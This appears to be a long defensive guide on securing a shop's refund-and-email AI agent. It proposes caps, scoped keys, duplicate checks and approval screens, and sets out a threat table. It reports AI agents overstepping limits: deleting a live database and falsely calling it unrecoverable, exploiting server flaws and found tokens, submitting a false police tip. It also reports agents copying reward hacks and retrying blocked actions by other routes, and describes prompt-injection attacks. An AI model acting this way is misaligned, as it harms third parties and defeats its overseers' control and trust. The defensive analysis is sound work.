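A study tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
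| The description and exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with so few volunteers, the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The consequence screen didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either layout.

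The accuracy of a screen like this depends on the software that assembles it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect statement of the consequence could mislead reviewers, but they have not yet tested that case. The shop can reduce the risk by naming the source of each fact and indicating which records are missing.

It is less clear whether the agent's note belongs on the screen at all. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its auto mode classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The classifier did worse at spotting overreaching actions when Anthropic included those messages and the tools' results in its input. A person may react differently, and a clerk dealing with a long complaint needs some guide to it. Putting the note last and marking it as unchecked is a reasonable compromise.

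### Asking less often

A clerk who had to approve an action in every task would have 29 seconds for each, less than the 33 seconds that people typically took with the consequence screen. If the clerk had to review only large refunds, and there were 20 a day, the reviews would take 11 minutes. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends this selective approach, warning that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". People who get too many requests may also stop looking at them. Of 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

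Small refunds would then depend on automatic limits and perhaps a classifier. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

Better screens can also lead the clerk to refuse more honest customers, which is easy to miss when false requests are rare. Suppose the clerk receives 100 large requests a week, one of them false. At the rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, replacing the short description with the consequence screen would prevent about 16 false refunds a year, but the clerk would also refuse about 300 more honest customers. The real numbers would probably differ, because the volunteers saw a bad request half the time and a clerk who rarely sees one is likely to be less suspicious. The clerk needs a third button, "ask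 for more evidence", so that doubt doesn't have to lead to a refusal.

### Confirmation and messages that the agent cannot alter

When a large refund looks doubtful, the clerk can confirm the facts through a separate channel that has to be outside the control of both the agent and the claimant. The clerk could ask the warehouse to look for the machine, or phone the customer on a number that was on the account before the complaint. Another email to the same inbox adds little, since a thief who wrote the first email could also answer the new one. AISI's case shows the same weakness, because one agent invented all the people who supported the malicious code.

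Customers also need a way to check what the agent tells them. Each email should state that an automated agent wrote it and explain how to reach a person. That alone will probably change little, since only 24% of the people in *Are You Sure?* who were shown the opening notice confirmed seeing it. Directing customers to their order page on the shop's website would help more, because the refund status there comes straight from the payment system.

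For messages about money, the shop can use the same kind of templates that limit what data the agent sends out. Its code would send a refund confirmation only after the payment system had recorded the refund. No template would ask customers to pay a fee or give bank details. If a free-text message contained a payment link or account number, the mail tool could hold it for a clerk to review.

The agent could still write in a free-text reply that a refund is on its way when none has been issued. The mail tool could use the payment system's records to add a line to every email, such as "Refunds on this order: none". A customer who sees both statements has a reason to contact the shop.

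## What can go wrong when nobody is attacking?

An agent can write something false without anybody having misled it, and it can do the wrong thing without anybody having attacked it. Such runaway behaviour goes beyond what the user wanted, and the shop's register contains three mechanisms:

- In R1, the agent repeats an action because nothing it reads shows that the job is done.
- In R2, it takes a destructive step, such as overwriting a true record, because that step lets it finish the task.
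- In R3, it meets a restriction and gets round it by permitted means.

An injection filter has nothing to detect in any of these cases. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to refund a €40 kettle. The payment system issues the refund but returns a time-out error, so the agent tries four more times, with the same result. The clerk's request is genuine, the error message comes from the shop's own system, and each refund names the right order and stays under €200. A filter that inspects one text at a time doesn't count refunds, so even if it caught every planted command, it would pass all five and the shop would pay €200 for a €40 kettle.

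### Repetition without a stopping condition

The agent's loop normally ends when the model writes a final answer, so an unclear tool result can keep it going. Another machine that always replies can also keep the agent running. If a customer's mailbox sends automatic holiday notices, each notice arrives in the shop's inbox as a new message, and the agent may answer it, which triggers another notice. A limit on steps per task would not stop this, because every notice starts a new task.

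*Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), Anthropic's account of a small shop that its models ran, describes two agents that kept each other talking. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the shopkeeping agent and the agent acting as its chief executive had been chatting all night.

Repetition can do harm even when the tool only reads. Khoo and colleagues give the example of an agent that overwhelms a database with repeated or inefficient queries. It also costs money, and long loops cost more per step, because each request to the model carries everything that came before. If every step adds *a* tokens, then *n* steps use

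*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. At 500 tokens per step and an assumed price of €2 per million tokens, an ordinary ten-step task costs about 6 cents. A loop of 1,000 steps costs about €500, which is 9,100 times as much for 100 times the steps. The real bill would be lower if the provider charged less for repeated text or the shop's software trimmed old steps.

### A destructive step to finish the task

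In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

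Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as an instruction, so nothing outside the model enforced it. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about recovery, the loss could have become permanent.

Newer models seem to do this less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* is a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of its model Mythos Preview. It reports that in coding work, when testers supplied the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, in 40–48%. A supplied opening can push a model towards a bad choice, so both rates are probably far higher than a user would see in ordinary work.

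The shop's version of this failure, a kettle falsely marked as returned, is harder to notice than an empty database because nothing crashes and no data disappears.

### Working round a restriction

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported a series of such cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories. Anthropic's Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data protected by a token or fee, and used URL-shortening services to get round limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

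Most of these cases are forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (report quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Claude was doing ordinary tasks, such as web searches and scientific analysis. Park's Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), describes two of the cases. When a public tool on a university's server returned an error, Mythos Preview used a flaw in the server's software to run its calculation there. Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly.

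The shop's agent would need no hacking skill to split a large refund into small ones.

According to Park, Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic also says people give agents vague tasks every day. One example is "Answer the next message in the inbox."

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of AISI's hacking exercise with Mythos 5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, though the monitoring can count only the cases it recognises. The shop's agent produces about 11,000 responses a day (ten tool calls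 and a final answer per task), so that rate would mean at most about one case a day.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and submitted it, leaving the name and contact fields empty. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone in the area who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

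In this case, the model treated a real form as practice material and created a false entry in somebody else's records, much like R2. No restriction blocked it. The text contained no hostile command or abusive language, so an ordinary guardrail filter would probably have passed it.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic found most of its cases by reviewing old evaluation records from July onwards. It has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring.

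A late discovery also gives the same fault time to recur. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests also filed 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. The government had processed none of them when they were discovered. If somebody had noticed the May application, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

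Anthropic found these cases in its own records and published them. They show that runaway behaviour can reach real websites, but the shop can't use them to get a rate for its register, because Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A team of agents adds another source of runaway behaviour, because each agent reads what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

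Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, in which code that passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, where agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents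 in teams that weren't given it.

Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table shows how some other changes affected the rate.

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the record (GPT-4.1) | 9% | 86% |
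| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, with only notes passed to a fresh agent | 32% | 39% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 agents | 30% | 12% |

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. An agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code fails. In the large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the other agents.

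The results apply most directly to teams of coding agents that share a record and have their work accepted by an automatic check. Even for such teams, they don't show how often a first cheat would arise, because Vaid planted it in most of the experiments. Every task also had a faulty test that honest work could not pass, which few real tasks have. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single model, and the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating also did not carry over when the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

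Field evidence is also limited. Each of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September involved a single instance of Claude, with no attempt to coordinate with other agents.

The shop has one agent, but its 1,000 daily tasks share notes and order records. If one task splits a €600 refund into three payments and the record marks them "paid", a later task could treat that as an accepted method. The closest comparison in the table is the handover through notes, where most of the effect disappeared. If the shop adds a second agent that reads the first one's finished cases, its setup will be more like Vaid's teams. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. For the shop, that would mean marking a refund "approved" only after code has checked it against the returns policy.

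### Caps on steps, spending and messages

An agent that sends one email every ten seconds sends 360 in an hour. If it starts at six in the evening and nobody checks until eight the next morning, it sends 5,040. A cap of three emails per customer per day limits the harm whether the cause is a time-out error, a holiday notice or a planted command, because the code in the mail tool counts messages without reading them.

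The shop should count each customer's emails over the previous 24 hours, because if the count resets at midnight, one customer could still get six emails that night. The shop also needs a cap on the total, such as 1,500 a day, because a faulty task working through the customer list could send 5,040 emails to 5,040 people without reaching anyone's personal cap. If ordinary work had already used 1,000 of the 1,500, the faulty task could send at most 500 more.

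A cap on steps limits the cost of each task. With a cap of 40 steps, four times the shop's usual ten, the loop in the earlier calculation would cost 82 cents instead of €500. The shop also needs a daily budget for model use, since a fault can keep starting new tasks that each stay under 40 steps. The program that sends requests to the model should enforce this budget, because a billing alert doesn't stop the spending and the person it notifies may be asleep.

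For R3, the shop can apply the €200 limit to the total refunded on an order instead of to each payment. The second refund of €200 would then go to a clerk.

### Duplicate checks and credentials for one task

A duplicate check would have prevented the five refunds for one kettle, which came to only €200 and so would have passed a daily cap. The shop's code gives each intended refund an identifier made from the order and the item, and the payment system pays only once for each identifier. If the same identifier arrives again, the system returns the result of the first payment, so the agent also gets confirmation that the refund went through.

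The code has to create the identifier, because if the agent created a new one for each attempt, the payment system would treat the five attempts as separate refunds. The identifier also has to distinguish two kettles in the same order, or a customer whose kettles both arrived cracked would be refunded for only one.

Credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to a system, can limit a fault to the task in which it starts. When the agent takes up Anna's complaint, the shop's code could issue a key that opens only Anna's order, permits one refund and expires when the task ends. The key wouldn't work if the agent went on to "fix" other orders. The code should attach the key to each request so that the agent never sees it. It should also keep other keys out of files the agent can read, since Mythos 5 used a token it found in a settings file.

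A narrow key doesn't make the one permitted change correct. The agent could still mark Anna's kettle as returned when it wasn't.

### Changes that the shop can undo

The shop can prevent that false entry by letting the agent record only "customer reports a return" and having the warehouse scanner write "returned" when the parcel arrives. When the agent needs to change a record, the database can keep the old value, the time and the task number, so a clerk can restore one entry without changing the others.

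Staging gives the shop time to act before a change takes effect. A sent email can't be recalled, but the mail tool could hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. At one email every ten seconds, about 60 messages would be waiting at any moment, and a clerk who noticed the fault could delete them all. The hold would delay every customer's email by ten minutes.

Backups are for larger losses, such as a deleted database. They have to be in an account the agent has no key to, or the same fault could destroy the backup too. Restoring last night's backup at five in the afternoon would erase most of the day's work, so the shop should do this only when it can't repair individual records.

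Backups help little against a false entry that nobody notices. If the shop keeps 30 days of backups and finds the error after 81 days, the same length of time that the police tip went unreported, every backup contains the error.

### Stopping the agent and noticing the fault

A runaway agent may not obey an instruction to stop, because the instruction is just more text in the model's input. A reliable stop works outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

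The shop could give its clerks a switch that cancels the agent's keys, ends its tasks and freezes the queue of outgoing mail. If the queue weren't frozen, emails would keep going out after the agent had stopped. The clerks would also need a list of interrupted tasks, because some customers would have received a refund but no message, or a message but no refund.

Somebody has to know when to use the switch. Simple counts would reveal most R1 faults, such as an identical tool call made three times in ten minutes. For R2, the shop can compare each day's returned items with the warehouse's scans, which would expose a false entry within a day. Both checks compare what the agent did with records it can't change, so they don't depend on how the agent describes its work.

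Outsiders notice faults too. The operator of one URL-shortening service reported the Claude models' use of it to Anthropic, which had already found the problem internally. A customer who gets the same email three times will probably complain, but the complaint would go to the inbox the faulty agent reads, so customers need another way to reach a person.

### Legitimate work that caps interrupt

Suppose the shop has to warn 800 customers about a dangerous kettle. With the usual 1,000 emails, that makes 1,800, and the cap of 1,500 would hold back 300 messages, perhaps including some of the warnings. A person should be able to raise the cap for a day, but the agent should not, because a fault could then raise it as well.

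The cap per customer causes smaller interruptions more often. Somebody whose parcel has gone missing may need five replies in an afternoon, and the cap would stop the fourth. A clerk would have five replies a day to check and send if this happened in one task out of 200, and 100 if it happened in one out of ten, on top of the approvals and alarms the clerk already has to handle. The shop can use a month of its logs to see how many tasks each possible cap would have stopped.

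Using two thresholds reduces the conflict. The shop's code alerts a clerk at the lower threshold but lets the agent continue, and it blocks the action at the higher one. The shop can then set the higher threshold well above normal use, which means fewer interrupted tasks but a somewhat larger loss from a fault.

The message an agent receives after a block can also affect what it does next. If the mail tool returns only an error, the agent may try the customer's second email address, much as the agents in Ray's tests sometimes found another route after a refusal. The tool should report that the case has gone to a clerk and that the task is over. It should also count messages per customer account instead of per address, so that the agent can't send three more emails to a second address.

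## How do you match each threat to the control that addresses it?

A small shop could not run every control described so far, because many of them delay honest customers or give the clerk more to check. It can choose among them by taking the same four steps for each threat in its register:

1. Name the fact that separates the harmful act from the permitted act it resembles.
2. Find an enforcement point that the act must pass through and that can see this fact.
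3. Put a control there.
4. Record what harm remains possible and who accepts it.

### The deciding fact

In R2, the agent marks a kettle as returned so that the refund tool will pay. An honest refund uses the same tool, order number and amount, and differs only in that the kettle is back in the warehouse. That difference shows up in the warehouse scanner's data but not in the agent's text, so a filter that reads the text can't detect it.

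For other threats, the deciding fact is harder to identify, but two rules of thumb help. One, from OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), is to ask what controls a company would place on a human employee in the same job. Customers will try to mislead anyone who can grant refunds, so companies don't rely on their support staff to spot every lie. They also use ordinary software to limit how much each customer can receive.

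The other rule comes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C recommends for its simplicity. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. While handling Anna's email, the agent could do only what Anna may do, such as look at her own orders and claim a refund under the policy. It couldn't look up Ben's address, because Anna can't. The shop's code would still have to identify whose email the agent is handling, but would no longer have to decide whether the email is an attack.

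### An enforcement point that can see the fact

A control can check only the actions that reach it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls, background programs and direct network connections. It also describes eight arrangements of controls, from none to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It runs the same 15 actions under each arrangement and compares each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel.

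One arrangement combined the agent software's permission checks with a gateway, a program that inspects tool calls on their way to the tools. Together they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked. A control in the kernel checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls.

Running both would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. But a kernel control receives file names and network addresses, not the tool or task behind an action. It might detect that the agent had contacted the payment company, but not that this was the second refund on one order. The tests also covered only four of the 15 routes, and Toyoda and colleagues counted an action as checked whether or not the control's decision was correct.

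The shop's agent can act only through its five tools, so checks inside those tools cover nearly everything it does. One exception is an image in the agent's answer, which the clerk's browser loads without a tool call. If the developers later let the agent run its own programs, it would have several more ways to act without going through the tools. The refund rules therefore belong in the code that holds the key to the payment system, because every refund has to go through that code.

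### The twelve threats and their controls

In the table, a control is a fixed rule if code can apply it using recorded facts, and an estimate if a person or a model has to judge.

| Threat | Deciding fact | Enforcement point | Control | Fixed rule or estimate | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1: planted command, then a refund | Does the shop owe this amount to this card? | Code that holds the payment key | Pay only the card used for the order, never more than the price paid; daily cap | Fixed rule | False claims about faults; unrequested refunds up to the cap |
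| I2: planted text in the agent's notes | Who first wrote this text? | Code that saves and opens notes | Source labels; refund tasks cannot open notes from the web | Fixed rule | False statements in tasks that may open the notes |
| I3: complaint worded to sway the agent | Would the policy allow this refund without the story? | Code that applies the returns policy | Form with fixed fields; small daily budget for goodwill | Estimate for the form, fixed rule for the budget | Misread complaints; up to €300 a day in goodwill |
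| D1: customer records emailed to an outsider | May this recipient read this record? | Lookup tool and mail tool | Lookup limited to the sender's own orders; labels naming permitted readers | Fixed rule | A thief using a customer's email account |
| D2: customer data in a web address | Could this address carry customer data? | Web tool | Code builds each address from a tracking number | Fixed rule | The little that a choice of page can reveal |
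| D3: wrong record or wrong recipient | May this recipient read this record? | Mail tool | Code fills in the recipient; labels as for D1 | Fixed rule | Missing or wrong labels |
| H1: false summary for the clerk | Do the shop's records support the claim? | Refund tool, then approval screen | Code rejects claims that the records contradict; the clerk judges the rest | Fixed rule, then estimate | The clerk's mistakes about facts that no record holds |
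| H2: false email to a customer | Is the statement true? | Mail tool | Templates for messages about money; refund status in every email | Fixed rule for refunds, estimate for the rest | Other false statements |
| H3: approval without reading | Did the clerk consider the request? | Approval queue | Fewer requests | Estimate | Careless approvals |
| R1: repeated emails or payments | Has this refund or email already gone out? | Payment system and mail tool | One identifier per refund; caps on emails | Fixed rule | Repeated emails below the caps |
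| R2: false entry in an order record | Is the item back in the warehouse? | Order database | Only the scanner can record a return | Fixed rule | Scanner errors; false entries in other fields |
| R3: one large refund split into three | How much has the shop already refunded on this order? | Code that holds the payment key | €200 limit on the order's total | Fixed rule | Refunds spread over several orders |

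Eight of the twelve rows use only fixed rules, and no row depends on a guardrail filter. But a fixed rule can give the wrong result if the record it reads is wrong. For example, if the scanner misses a parcel, the rule for R2 will refuse an honest customer every time.

The shop's owner should be the one to accept the residual risks, since neither the developers nor the filter's supplier will pay for the losses. David C stresses that risk owners need to know that no product can fully remove prompt injection.

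### I1: a planted command and a refund

Whether the email contains a command can't be the deciding fact for I1, because an honest customer who writes "please refund my kettle" is also asking the agent to act, and the best attacks no longer look like commands. OpenAI describes one from 2025 that posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant was authorised to retrieve employee details and submit them to a compliance system. In tests with one particular user request, it worked half the time. OpenAI says that classifiers of incoming text don't usually catch such attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

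It is better to check whether the shop owes this amount to this card. The shop's records show which card it charged for the order, how much it charged and how much it has already refunded. The code that holds the payment key can check all of this without reading the email. This check guarantees which card receives the money and limits the amount, but it can't confirm that the claim is true, because the records don't show whether the kettle arrived cracked.

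The owner can reasonably accept the two risks that remain. Customers can make false claims about faults, but the shop faced that risk before it had an agent. A vandal can also trigger refunds with other people's order numbers, but the shop knows who received the money and can ask for it back.

### D1: customer records in an email to an outsider

Many filters check whether an outgoing email contains personal data. Most useful replies do, if only a name and a delivery date, so this check can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate reply. An email leaks data when its recipient isn't allowed to read the record the data came from. If the shop labels each record with its permitted readers, its code can look this up instead of someone having to judge it.

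Limiting the lookup to the verified sender's own orders is simpler and stops many leaks earlier, because a planted command can then expose only records the sender could already request.

These controls protect data only where they operate. For example, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that access rules for retrieved documents don't protect secrets a developer has put in the model's instructions. The shop therefore also has to check whether a control covers the agent's notes and logs, because neither passes through the mail tool.

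OpenAI uses a different control in ChatGPT. Its software tries to detect when a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation. It either blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. This control suits someone watching their own assistant. At the shop, each confirmation request would go to a clerk who may not know the customer, and the extra requests would make H3 worse.

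The main residual risk is a thief who has taken over a customer's email account. The customer would bear most of the harm, so the owner shouldn't accept this risk as readily as a risk to the shop's own money. The shop could reduce it by keeping order histories out of emails and asking customers to log in to see them.

### H1: a false summary and a large refund

The shop wants the €900 espresso machine back before it pays the refund. The scanner already records whether the machine has arrived, so the refund tool can reject a false request before it reaches the clerk. This replaces part of the estimate in H1 with a fixed rule and shortens the queue.

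The clerk then decides what can't be checked against records, such as whether a photo shows damage from transport or from a fall, and will still make some mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests even with the best screen. At that rate, if the shop receives one false request a week, it would approve about 13 a year and lose €7,800 at €600 each. If the scanner can settle half of these cases, the number falls to about six. The owner can compare that loss with the cost of having a second person check the largest refunds.

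### What a check before each action can guarantee

In July 2026, Ray worked out which policies a runtime gate, a check that decides on each action before it happens, can enforce exactly. To enforce a policy exactly, the gate must stop every violation and never interfere with permitted behaviour. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- the transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap in a day;
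- after the user revokes permission, the assistant must send nothing more;
- the assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

For the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a new transfer only if it would not push the total above the cap. If the cap is €200 and the recipient has already received €150 that day, a transfer of €50 goes through and one of €51 does not. For the revocation rule, the gate only has to store whether the user has withdrawn permission. The gate can enforce both rules exactly, provided that every action passes through it and, for the cap, that it has a clock the agent can't change.

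Ray proves that exact enforcement is possible only under two conditions. Each violation must become definite at a particular action, so the gate can refuse it. The gate must also be able to recognise that action from its memory and the facts available to it.

The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. A missing confirmation could always arrive later, so the rule is never definitely broken, and the gate can't take back a payment it has already allowed. The shop can avoid the problem by having ordinary code send the confirmation.

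The personal-data rule fails the second condition. The gate can look up the approved list, but "contains personal data" requires a judgement, and a model that makes it will sometimes be wrong. A strict judge blocks more harmless emails and a lenient one misses more violations. For a single decision, Ray states the limit as

*B*(*β*) = roc(*β*)

Here *β* is the largest share of violations that the shop is willing to miss, and *B*(*β*) is the smallest share of harmless actions that the gate must then block by mistake. The right-hand side is the judge's trade-off curve (its receiver operating characteristic), which gives the lowest false-block rate that any rule using the same information can achieve. Adding filters that use the same information can't lower the rate below this curve, but better information can, such as knowing who gave the instruction.

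The formula assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless actions stays fixed and that the gate's decisions don't affect which actions reach it later. An agent that tries another route after being blocked breaks the second assumption. Ray gives an example of two systems with identical curves. One stops after a refusal, but the other may propose a new violation, so it needs more blocking to stay safe. An attacker who rewords emails until they pass breaks the first assumption, because the curve is based on older attacks.

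Catching more attacks can mean blocking most harmless instructions. Ray set the threshold of one model, Gemma-2-9B, with a procedure meant to keep its miss rate at or below 10%. On average it missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a 5% target, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 judges. The small sample explains much of this. However good the judge is, this kind of procedure can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) from *n* known attacks unless it blocks everything. Ray had only about 17 or 18 attacks for setting each threshold, which puts that limit just above 5%. A team with several hundred labelled examples could probably get a better trade-off.

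Ray treats human approval as exact only if the approver never makes a mistake, so the theory gives no guarantee for H1 or H3. It does give the shop a reason to keep its rules simple, because no program can always determine whether rules written in a sufficiently complex language could ever block anything. A program can check this for caps and revocations like those in the example, so the developers could find a rule that never takes effect.

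### How a limit changes the sum

A filter that catches seven of ten injections a day misses three. That doesn't tell the shop what the three could cost, but the refund limit does. If each missed injection yields one refund of at most €200, the shop can lose at most

3 × €200 = €600 a day

This holds even if the agent obeys all three commands. Without the €200 limit, each email could claim the price of a €900 espresso machine, for a total of €2,700.

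The bound fails if one injection can cause more than one refund. A task capped at 40 steps leaves room for 39 refunds after the agent reads the email, which would total €7,800. Three such tasks would cost €23,400. A key that permits one refund per task prevents this, unless the planted text gets into the agent's notes and triggers refunds again in later tasks. A limit on each order's total doesn't prevent it, because each refund can be for a different order.

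The three missed injections are also an average, which a thief can raise by reusing wording that passes the filter. A daily cap on all automatic refunds limits the loss regardless of how many attacks there are or how many refunds each one causes. If honest small refunds usually total €1,500 a day and the cap is €2,500, attackers can take at most €2,500 a day. But if an attacker uses up the cap by ten in the morning, honest customers have to wait until somebody raises it.

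### Why layers do not simply multiply

People often justify several layers of defence by multiplying their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this reasoning and asks whether the layers might share the same failures. For two filters, the correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each of the two filters misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second filter misses 80% of the attacks that the first misses, 10% × 80% = 8% get past both. The shop can't tell which case it is in from the individual miss rates alone, because they only show that the combined rate is between 0% and 10%.

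In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often two controls miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a gate should block. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%, so each judge missed about half of what the other missed. Pairing one judge with a set of 174 text patterns worked much better. The patterns alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

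This suggests that the shop should combine controls that work in different ways. A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang added more patterns for cloud services, the pattern layer missed a fifth fewer attacks, but a group of three judges had also caught all the attacks that the new patterns caught. Independence isn't enough either, because an independent layer can still miss many attacks. On one set of actions that the original patterns weren't written for, the pattern layer missed 52.9%. Yang also used fixed examples, whereas an attacker who knew both layers could look for actions that both miss.

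One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. If the shop's clerk approves requests without reading them, the higher figure applies to the shop.

Layers can do even worse when somebody attacks them as a whole. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that attacks on a combination of six jailbreak defences succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with the 47.3% predicted from the overlap between the defences' separate failures. A seven-layer version refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% that at least one of its layers refused when run separately. These were defences for chat models, so the rates don't apply to the shop, but they are a good reason to measure a combination directly.

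The shop's best pairing is a filter that reads the email and a refund rule that reads the order record, because wording that gets past the filter doesn't change which card was charged. Fixed rules can also share failures. If both the refund tool and the clerk's screen rely on the scanner, one faulty scan will give both the wrong information.

### Where a filter earns its cost

At the rates assumed earlier, a filter that catches 70% of injections would prevent about 51 harmful actions a year. If each is a €200 refund, the filter would save about €10,200 a year. But a clerk would have to check about 107 alarms a day. At two minutes each and an assumed wage of €20 an hour, that would cost about €26,000 a year.

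The shop can improve this by scanning only text that strangers wrote. Suppose each task reads one email and one web page, and all the injections arrive in them. Scanning those 2,000 outputs would give about 27 alarms a day, and checking them would cost about €6,600 a year. The shop could also scan the delivery notes in order records, without scanning the rest of each record.

The savings shrink once refunds can go only to the card that paid, because a thief then gains nothing from a planted command. The filter is more useful for threats that the fixed rules cover less well, such as planted text in the agent's notes (I2) and false emails (H2).

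The step where the agent saves a note is an especially good place for a filter because false alarms do little harm there. If the filter wrongly flags a courier's page, the agent doesn't save it and has to look it up again next time. The shop can therefore set a low threshold to catch more attacks, and no clerk has to review the alarms.

For incoming email, the filter could only record its alarms while a clerk checks a sample. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, and recommends watching for failed tool calls, which could reveal the early attempts. A sudden rise in the filter's alarms could give a similar warning.

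### Threats without a good control

The controls for three threats in the table remain weak. No record can show whether a sad story is true (I3), whether every sentence in a free-text email is accurate (H2) or whether the clerk thought about a request (H3). For these threats, the shop can remove a tool, narrow the agent's task or accept the risk.

**Removing a tool** often sacrifices little. The agent uses the web tool mainly for couriers' tracking pages, and ordinary code could fetch the delivery date instead. Removing the tool would eliminate D2, and the agent would no longer read the web pages that make I2 possible. A clerk could look up a courier's claims procedure on the few occasions it changes.

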